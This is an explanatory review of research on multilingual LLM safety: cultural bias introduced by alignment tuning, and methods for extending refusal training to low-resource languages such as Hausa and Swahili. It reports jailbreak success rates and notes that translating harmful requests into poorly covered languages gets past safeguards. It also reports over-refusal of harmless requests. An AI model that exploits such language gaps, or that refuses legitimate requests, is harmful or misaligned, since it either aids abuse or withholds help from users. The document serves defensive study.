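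In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral base models with tuned versions to measure how tuning affected different groups of users. In one test, the models had to name a secret word from transcripts of a game in which one player gives clues to it. Before tuning, accuracy was only about 5% to 8% and differed by about one point between American, Indian and Nigerian English. One instruction-tuned Mistral gained 29.3 points on American English, 20.3 on Nigerian and 15.2 on Indian. The largest gap between the three varieties after tuning was 17.1 points, and preference tuning changed little.

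Tuning improved the models' performance on all three dialects, but most on American English. The small gap before tuning doesn't show that the base models understood the dialects equally well, because those models failed at the game almost every time. Pretraining may have created a difference that became visible only after tuning.

*Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in 20 safety classifiers. Their accuracy on harmful content was 82.8% in standard American English and averaged 67.1% across 50 other dialects. Training on dialect examples nearly removed the overall gap, although the classifiers still missed more harmful content in six dialects. The paper presents the remaining gap as evidence that tuning can't fully make up for pretraining.

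Tuning also helped in other languages. Ryan and colleagues found that reading comprehension improved in most of nine languages and never got significantly worse. When the task was to extract answers from a passage, results depended on the model. Tülu 2 improved in most languages. Its developers had meant to use English data, but 13.1% of the examples were in other languages. Zephyr, whose instruction data was 99.9% English, got significantly worse in six of the nine. All four chat models did worse in Bengali, which had only 71 examples in Tülu's data and none in Zephyr's.

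For opinions, the researchers used 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. One asks whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable. About 16% of Americans and 86% of Jordanians said it was unacceptable. The researchers compared the probabilities a model gave the answers with the shares of people who chose them:

agreement = 1 − D(model's probabilities, country's shares)

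D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of numbers are identical. Llama 2's base model agreed with Nigerians more than with Americans by 2.5 percentage points, but after tuning it agreed with Americans more by 3.5 points. The base model already agreed with Americans more than with Jordanians or Chinese people. After tuning, the gap grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points for Jordanians and from 1.4 to 3.1 for Chinese people. Tuning did not significantly change how much the model agreed with Germans and Australians relative to Americans.

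These shifts are small, and some may occur because tuning concentrates probability on fewer answers, which changes D even when the favored answer stays the same. American staff can't fully explain the shifts, because Yi, a Chinese model tuned almost entirely on Chinese text, also moved away from Jordanian, Chinese and Nigerian opinion relative to American opinion.

The preference data for the three open preference-tuned models came from GPT-4 instead of people. One of these models, Starling, has a public reward model, which the researchers gave 554 questions such as which country has the best flag. It ranked the United States above 99.4% of other countries, and its rankings closely matched those of Americans in opinion polls. But a bias in a reward model doesn't automatically reach the finished assistant. The language model trained with this reward model roughly kept its base model's rankings,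 probably because such questions rarely came up in training.

### Shared standards and local definitions of harm

If judgements of harm differ between countries, developers have to decide how much of a safety policy should apply everywhere. The case for shared standards is strongest for content that is dangerous anywhere, such as instructions for weapons. Lucas and colleagues argue that abandoning such standards would leave speakers of low-resource languages without protection. It would also help anyone willing to translate a harmful request into the least protected language.

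Recognizing other harms depends on local knowledge. The paper's examples include caste slurs in South Asia and sectarian incitement in the Middle East, which a system trained on English may miss. Such a system may also mistake an ordinary question about religious practice for extremism. The low refusal rates on IndoSafety, whose prompts native speakers wrote or edited, are consistent with models missing local harms.

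Lucas and colleagues propose a compromise in which a shared minimum covers the gravest harms and affected communities define the rest. Some safety data already separates global from local harms. Developers would also publish, for each language, how often attacks succeed and how often the model refuses requests that the community considers legitimate.

Deciding who speaks for a community is the hard part. The paper cites a count of at least 22 countries that require automated moderation to remove disfavored speech. One of its main examples is a student asking in Javanese about Indonesia's mass killings of 1965–66, which it calls a suppressed part of the country's history. If officials wrote the local rules, they could forbid that question, though survivors' families would probably want it answered. A single policy for Arabic would also cover people in countries with very different laws and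 customs. Local definitions seem most useful for recognizing abuse that outsiders would miss, and riskiest when used to justify withholding information.

### Checking the evidence for a "dual curse"

Lucas and colleagues say that speakers of low-resource languages face a "dual curse" of more harmful output and less useful help. They open their paper by claiming that GPT-5 produces ethnic slurs and conspiracy theories in Javanese but refuses to in English, and that it refuses to answer a Javanese student's question but answers the same question from an English speaker. They credit both findings to Shen and colleagues, whose study appeared in January 2024, well before GPT-5 was released.

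A later passage attributes the same behavior to GPT-4, which Shen and colleagues did test. In Javanese, they found a harmful rate of 34%. But they used only harmful requests, so their study can't show that any model refuses a student's legitimate question. Several of the position paper's numbers also change when traced to their source:

| Claim in the position paper | What Shen and colleagues measured |
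|---|---|
| Harmful output rises from 1% in English to 35% in low-resource languages | The 1% is for a group of nine high-resource languages that doesn't include English. Their summary gives 35% for low-resource languages, but the rates they list average 30% |
| Instruction following drops by 20 points | The share of harmful requests that got a relevant response, including a refusal |
| Reward models do no better than chance in low-resource languages, whatever their size | One multilingual reward model, trained in two ways |
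| RLHF brings only a 2.4% improvement in low-resource languages (credited to Dang and colleagues) | The same figure appears in their own RLHF experiment, where the harmful rate fell from 80.4% to 78.0% |

Lucas and colleagues do acknowledge that the harm gap and the reward-model result come mainly from this one study and need independent replication.

Speakers of low-resource languages can get both less protection and more mistaken refusals. The three models that Aziz and colleagues tested refused fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones in low-resource languages than in high-resource languages.

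## Extending safety training to more languages, and losing it in later fine-tuning

Developers who want to protect speakers of languages other than English have little research to build on. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from meetings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading society for language-processing research, between 2020 and 2024. English-only safety papers outnumbered those covering other languages by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared only about a tenth as often as English, and Afrikaans appeared in only one paper, which covered some 30 languages. About half of the English-only papers did not name the language studied. Of the 24 top-ranked models with a published report, 20 supported many languages, but only 5 of the reports described multilingual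 safety training and testing.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* started with about 1,500 records and found only 50 studies that fitted its review. It groups the proposed repairs by whether they change the training data, the training objective or the inside of the model.

### Safety data in more languages

The most direct way to extend safety training to another language is to train on harmful requests in that language. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers of eight languages to write harmful prompts, about 900 per language. The writers labeled each harm as global, meaning people anywhere would recognize it, or local, meaning understanding it requires cultural or historical knowledge. Asking how to hire a hitman is a global harm. One local example in Russian depended on an ethnic slur.

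The researchers took 100 prompts per language and had a language model write variations on them. Two models answered each prompt, and GPT-4 picked the better answer. This gave 5,457 safety examples, which the researchers mixed with 30,000 general ones. They then tuned the 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 in English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic. GPT-4 and native speakers both judged a sample of the answers to harmful prompts, and GPT-4 also compared answers to ordinary requests with the original model's:

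| Further tuning | Harmful, according to GPT-4 | Harmful, according to people | Ordinary answers preferred to the original's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8% | 56.7% | – |
| SFT | 11.2% | 25.6% | 67.4% |
| DPO only | 22.3% | 38.3% | 48% |
| SFT, then DPO | 14.4% | 30.5% | 71% |

Human raters found about twice as much harm as GPT-4 did, so the rates of harmful output based on GPT-4 alone are probably too low. But both ranked the four versions in the same order, which makes the improvement credible. SFT gave the safest model, and adding DPO made it a little more helpful and a little less safe. Harmful output fell in all six languages, though by 79% in Arabic and only 32% in French. The tuned versions were all worse at translation than the original model.

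Aakanksha and colleagues also trained versions on only one kind of harm. The table shows the rates of harmful responses after SFT and DPO. The first row is calculated from the reductions the paper reports.

| Safety examples in training | Global harms | Local harms |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 36% | 26% |
| Global only | 12.2% | 10.7% |
| Local only | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| Both | 12.9% | 10.6% |

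Training on examples of either kind of harm also reduced the other kind. Local examples worked best for both, which surprised the researchers, who have no firm explanation. A model may have to learn more from a harm that isn't obvious from the wording. With SFT alone, the three mixtures differed by less than two points, so the advantage may depend on the training method. The test prompts also came from the same group of writers as the training prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that local examples from Russia would help a model recognize local harms in Indonesia.

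*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* reports a similar benefit in 12 European languages, where DPO on multilingual data could improve safety without lowering scores on a multilingual test of general knowledge. All the languages in these two studies have a fair amount of text available.

### Refusals in Hausa

Hausa, a major West African language, is a harder case. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) machine-translated into Hausa 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, an English dataset of harmful prompts with better and worse answers. Human editors then corrected 3,000 of the translations. They fixed the grammar, restored harmful meanings that the translation had softened, adjusted the formality, and replaced Western organizations and situations with local ones.

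The researchers tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on the corrected examples alone or on all 10,000, using SFT or SFT followed by DPO. Google's Gemini judged the replies to 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. The last two columns show scores from 0 to 1, with half credit for a partly helpful answer or for medium-quality language.

| Version | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Helpfulness | Language quality of replies to harmful requests |
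|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 9.6% | 0.256 | 0.021 |
| SFT, 3,000 examples | 100% | 40.5% | 0.180 | 0.238 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 100% | 24.5% | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| SFT and DPO, 3,000 examples | 100% | 11.0% | 0.255 | 0.023 |
| SFT and DPO, 10,000 examples | 100% | 11.0% | 0.235 | 0.036 |

The original model's perfect refusal rate reflects poor Hausa rather than safety. The scoring had only two classes, safe and unsafe, so a reply that neither refused nor gave usable advice counted as safe. For example, when a prompt asked how to steal candles from a particular shop, the model rambled about the shop and its candles. Gemini rated 96.2% of the original model's replies to harmful requests as low in quality.

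No version was best at everything. The one trained with SFT on all 10,000 examples wrote the best Hausa and gave the most helpful answers, but it refused a quarter of harmless requests. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches a model how to refuse in Hausa and that DPO teaches it when to refuse. The claim about DPO is doubtful, because DPO may have undone most of what SFT had taught. The DPO versions are very close to the original model on every measure in the table and in their sample replies. Asked about the candles, both wrote incoherent text about the shop. When a user asked what "dahu" is (a millet dish), the original and both DPO versions answered in Chinese.

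The study also doesn't show whether quality or quantity of data matters more, because the larger dataset contains the smaller one and the researchers didn't train a model on the uncorrected examples alone. Adding 7,000 rough translations helped SFT but made almost no difference to DPO. The researchers point out that many of the added pairs contained two safe answers, so comparing them taught the model little about harm.

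Gemini was the only judge, and it may have overrated fluent answers. When one SFT version described dahu as an organization that looks after animals, Gemini rated the answer helpful and high in quality.

### Copying the English preference for safe answers

Translated pairs are a poor guide when the translation is bad. Zhao, Hu and colleagues therefore use a model's behavior in English as the target for other languages. Their method, which Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, call multilingual reward gap optimization, starts by measuring how strongly a model prefers a safe answer y_w to an unsafe answer y_l:

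RG = (1/|y_w|) log π(y_w | x) − (1/|y_l|) log π(y_l | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. Like DPO, the method uses the model's own probabilities as the reward, so it needs no reward model. Dividing by length keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they contain more tokens.

For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the average gap was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. This means a typical token of a safe answer was about 4.9 times as probable as a typical token of an unsafe one in English, but the two were nearly equally probable in Swahili. Attacks on the model succeeded 9% of the time in English and 57% in Swahili. The gap is only loosely related to the attack success rate, however. Chinese and Korean had similar gaps, 0.36 and 0.29, but attacks succeeded 22% of the time in Chinese and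 50% in Korean.

Training then lowers

loss = (β · RG_target − RG_English)² + ‖h − h_ref‖²

The first part of the loss compares the gap in the target language with the original model's gap for the same pair in English. With β set to 1 for illustration, a Swahili gap of 0.05 and an English gap of 1.58 give a loss of 2.34. If training raises the Swahili gap to 1.0, the loss falls to 0.34, and at 1.58 it is zero. DPO has no such stopping point and keeps widening the gap, including in pairs where the translation is wrong. The second part keeps the model's activations for English prompts, h, close to their original values, h_ref, to preserve its English ability.

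Zhao and colleagues used 100 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF in each of seven languages. The table shows how often attacks on Llama 3.1 succeeded in MultiJail, a test of harmful requests in several languages:

| Training | English | Korean | Bengali | Swahili | Average of six languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6% | 52.4% | 49.5% | 37.8% | 31.9% |
| DPO | 6.4% | 15.9% | 22.9% | 37.1% | 14.7% |
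| MPO | 2.2% | 4.8% | 12.4% | 10.8% | 6.0% |

DPO barely reduced successful attacks in Swahili, while MPO prevented most of them. Scores on general tests in the target languages barely changed, except in mathematics, where they rose from 40.1% to 44.7%. But MPO still needs a safe and an unsafe answer, both translated, for every prompt.

### Making translated prompts look alike inside the model

Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, run ordinary safety training in English and add a second loss that makes the model's activations more similar for translations of the same prompt. This method doesn't require translated answers. If a Swahili request and its English original produce the same activations in the model's last layer, a refusal learned in English should carry over to Swahili.

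The method takes the activations at the last token of a prompt in each of m languages, shortens each list with a simple learned formula, and scales it to a length of 1. The m lists become the columns of a matrix, whose singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on measure how far the columns spread along different perpendicular directions, starting with the largest. If all the lists point the same way, every singular value except σ₁ is zero. The added loss is

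L_consistency = −log( exp(σ₁/τ) / Σⱼ exp(σⱼ/τ) )

averaged over the prompts, where τ is a setting that controls how sharply the loss reacts. The full objective is the usual safety loss plus a weight λ times this one.

With two languages, the singular values are √(1 + c) and √(1 − c), where c is the similarity of the two lists, from 0 if they are at right angles to 1 if they are identical. When τ is 1, the loss falls from 0.69 at c = 0 to 0.43 at c = 0.6 and 0.22 at c = 1.

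Bu and colleagues tested this on ten languages with English DPO as the safety training. They also retrained MPO on the same data for comparison. These are the shares of safe replies from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5:

| Training | English | Bengali | Swahili | Kurdish | Average of ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 53.3% | 6.1% | 12.2% | 59.6% |
| English DPO | 99.4% | 70.6% | 7.2% | 17.2% | 66.4% |
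| MPO | 81.1% | 77.2% | 4.4% | 42.8% | 65.5% |
| English DPO with consistency loss | 99.4% | 95.0% | 92.8% | 97.2% | 95.9% |

The gains are very large for a method that uses only translated prompts, and the model also became safer in languages left out of training, such as Thai and Vietnamese. The effect on general ability varied by model. On a multilingual knowledge test, Qwen2.5 fell from 55.2% to 52.7%, while Google's Gemma 2 rose from 49.3% to 54.6%. Applying the loss to the last layer improved safety the most, but applying it to middle-to-late layers did less damage to Qwen2.5's knowledge in other languages.

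On MultiJail, Swahili attacks on the same MPO version succeeded only 0.3% of the time, even though MPO's other Swahili result looks like a failure. Both results can be right if most of the model's Swahili replies were neither safe nor harmful, and so probably irrelevant or unreadable. How a study scores such replies can reverse its conclusion. Zhao and colleagues counted everything except a meaningful refusal as a successful attack, and so reported that 98% of Swahili attacks on the original Qwen2.5 succeeded. The Hausa study reported a refusal rate of 100% for the same original model. The two studies tested different languages, but the model is weak in both.

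The main comparisons for MPO and the consistency loss also leave out over-refusal. A method that makes activations more alike could cause over-refusal, because in some low-resource languages models already have trouble telling harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them.

### More pretraining text and direct edits

If a model has learned too little of a language, no safety training objective can make it answer well in that language. Shen and colleagues tested extra multilingual pretraining on Llama 2, and it made the model only slightly safer. This result comes from one model, so it doesn't rule out larger gains from pretraining on much more text in the low-resource languages themselves.

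Other researchers change a trained model directly. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes methods that copy safety-related layers from one model into another, edit a small subset of a model's parameters, or steer only the components linked to harmful output in a given language. The calibrated classifier of Aziz, Hanif and Koto is a method of this kind. These methods need little data, but they can only use safety behavior that some model has already learned.

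### Copying a stronger model's refusals

A cheaper way to get safety data in many languages is to collect a safer model's answers and train a weaker model to imitate them. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and tuned three smaller models on those answers.

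They used Low-Rank Adaptation (LoRA), a common way to tune a model cheaply. It leaves each original table of parameters W₀ fixed and adds a correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

Training changes only B and A, which are much smaller than W₀. If W₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers, while B and A with a width r of 16 together hold 128,000. The ratio α/r scales the correction.

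All three models gave more unsafe answers on MultiJail after copying o1-mini, which itself answered unsafely only 3.1% of the time:

| Model | Before | After copying all answers | After copying only simple refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Gemma 2's increase of 16.6 points was by far the largest. Llama 3's increase was too small to distinguish from chance when the researchers repeated the training.

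Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the damage to ambiguous examples. An AI judge classed 57% of o1-mini's answers as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" cases, which discussed a sensitive subject carefully without giving harmful help. After the researchers removed the boundary cases, two of the models became safer than at the start, but Gemma 2 was still about 7 points worse.

Those careful answers resemble the ones that OpenAI's safe-completion training rewards. A small model trained on them may learn to discuss dangerous subjects without learning where to stop. But if they are removed, a model trained only on flat refusals of harmful prompts may also refuse more harmless ones, which the study didn't measure. Removing them also didn't prevent a decline in reasoning. Llama 3's score on school mathematics fell from 70.4% to 62.6% after training on all the answers and to 61.5% after training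 on only the simple refusals.

Improving a model's skill in a language can also expose unsafe behavior that its poor replies had hidden. Before tuning, 87% of Qwen3's replies to harmful requests in Swahili were irrelevant or badly formed. Tuning cut that share by about 10 percentage points, even though the training data contained no Swahili, and the share of unsafe answers rose by a similar amount.

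### Harmless tuning can change safety

Many organizations take a finished model and tune it further for a particular task or language. This can change how the model handles harmful requests, even if the new training data includes nothing about safety. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes one study in which a safety-tuned model became less safe after further training on only harmless text in a new language, or even an invented one.

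Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues ran the broadest test of this, with 357 models, in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026). They had a Gemini model write 1,000 ordinary instructions with answers, checked that none concerned safety, and translated them from English into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They used LoRA to tune six small models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, each on one language at a time, and repeated each run three times. Then they gave every model 440 harmful requests in English and in its tuning language, using translations that native speakers had corrected.

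The table shows how often three of the smallest models complied, before and after one pass over the tuning data:

| Model | Tuning language | Harmful requests in English | Harmful requests in the tuning language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1 billion parameters) | English | 30.2% to 65.5% | – |
| | Portuguese | 30.2% to 72.0% | 17.7% to 60.3% |
| | Hindi | 30.2% to 76.8% | 16.6% to 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | English | 34.5% to 38.4% | – |
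| | Portuguese | 34.5% to 49.5% | 13.2% to 25.8% |
| | Hindi | 34.5% to 50.5% | 23.0% to 13.7% |
| Qwen3 (0.6 billion) | English | 83.2% to 69.8% | – |
| | Portuguese | 83.2% to 72.5% | 65.7% to 43.0% |
| | Hindi | 83.2% to 36.5% | 42.3% to 4.8% |

Fine-tuning on the same harmless content made Gemma 3 comply with far more harmful requests and Qwen3 with far fewer. Qwen3's drop probably reflects a collapse in general quality rather than an improvement in safety, because the tuned model also complied with fewer harmless requests.

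After tuning on Portuguese, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. But tuning it in languages other than English generally made it comply less with harmful requests in English. The model would therefore have appeared safer to a developer who tested it only in English.

General ability did not predict these changes. Better scores on a short knowledge test came with more compliance in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, but with less or unchanged compliance in several other models. Hawkins and colleagues also measured how far tuning moved the direction in each model's activations that separates harmful from harmless prompts. The size of this shift alone was not a reliable warning sign either. English tuning moved the direction furthest in five of the six models, yet often changed compliance the least. In both Llama models, the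 smallest shifts came with the largest increases in compliance, while in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and Qwen3 they came with more refusals.

### How far these results apply

The main experiments used models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, a size people often run on phones and laptops but far smaller than the leading assistants. The training was also fairly aggressive, with α/r set to 8. At a milder setting of 2, the smallest Gemma 3's compliance in English rose from 30.2% to between 37% and 45%, a much smaller increase than at 8. The milder setting made no difference on Hindi requests, where the Hindi-tuned model still complied with 43%.

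The researchers then tried the milder setting on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion, using only English and Hindi. Llama again complied more with harmful requests in English, and the Qwen models complied less. The direction of the effect therefore seems to depend on the model family at these sizes too, but results from three models and two languages are weak evidence about much larger systems.

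Translation adds some uncertainty. Native speakers judged 17% of the sampled Irish tuning examples inaccurate, compared with at most 2% in the other languages. The researchers also translated replies back into English for automatic scoring, which preserved the meaning of only 74% of sampled Irish and Tagalog replies. For Portuguese, it preserved the meaning of 94%, so translation errors are unlikely to account for a fourfold increase.

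### Testing after every round of tuning

A company that tunes a model on Portuguese customer-service messages should test it with harmful requests in Portuguese before and after tuning. It should also test in English, because several models became less safe in English after tuning in another language. If customers also write in Spanish, it should test in Spanish too. Hawkins and colleagues tested only English and the tuning language, so their results don't show what happens in a third.

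Each test should count harmful answers, refusals of harmless requests and unusable replies separately. In Hausa, an untuned model looked perfectly safe because of its unusable replies, and the same kind of text can count as a successful attack under a different scoring rule. The company should check the lowest-scoring language as well as the average. Yong and colleagues give the example of Vicuna, an early open model that averaged 69.3 for harmlessness across the languages tested but scored 18.4 in Bengali.
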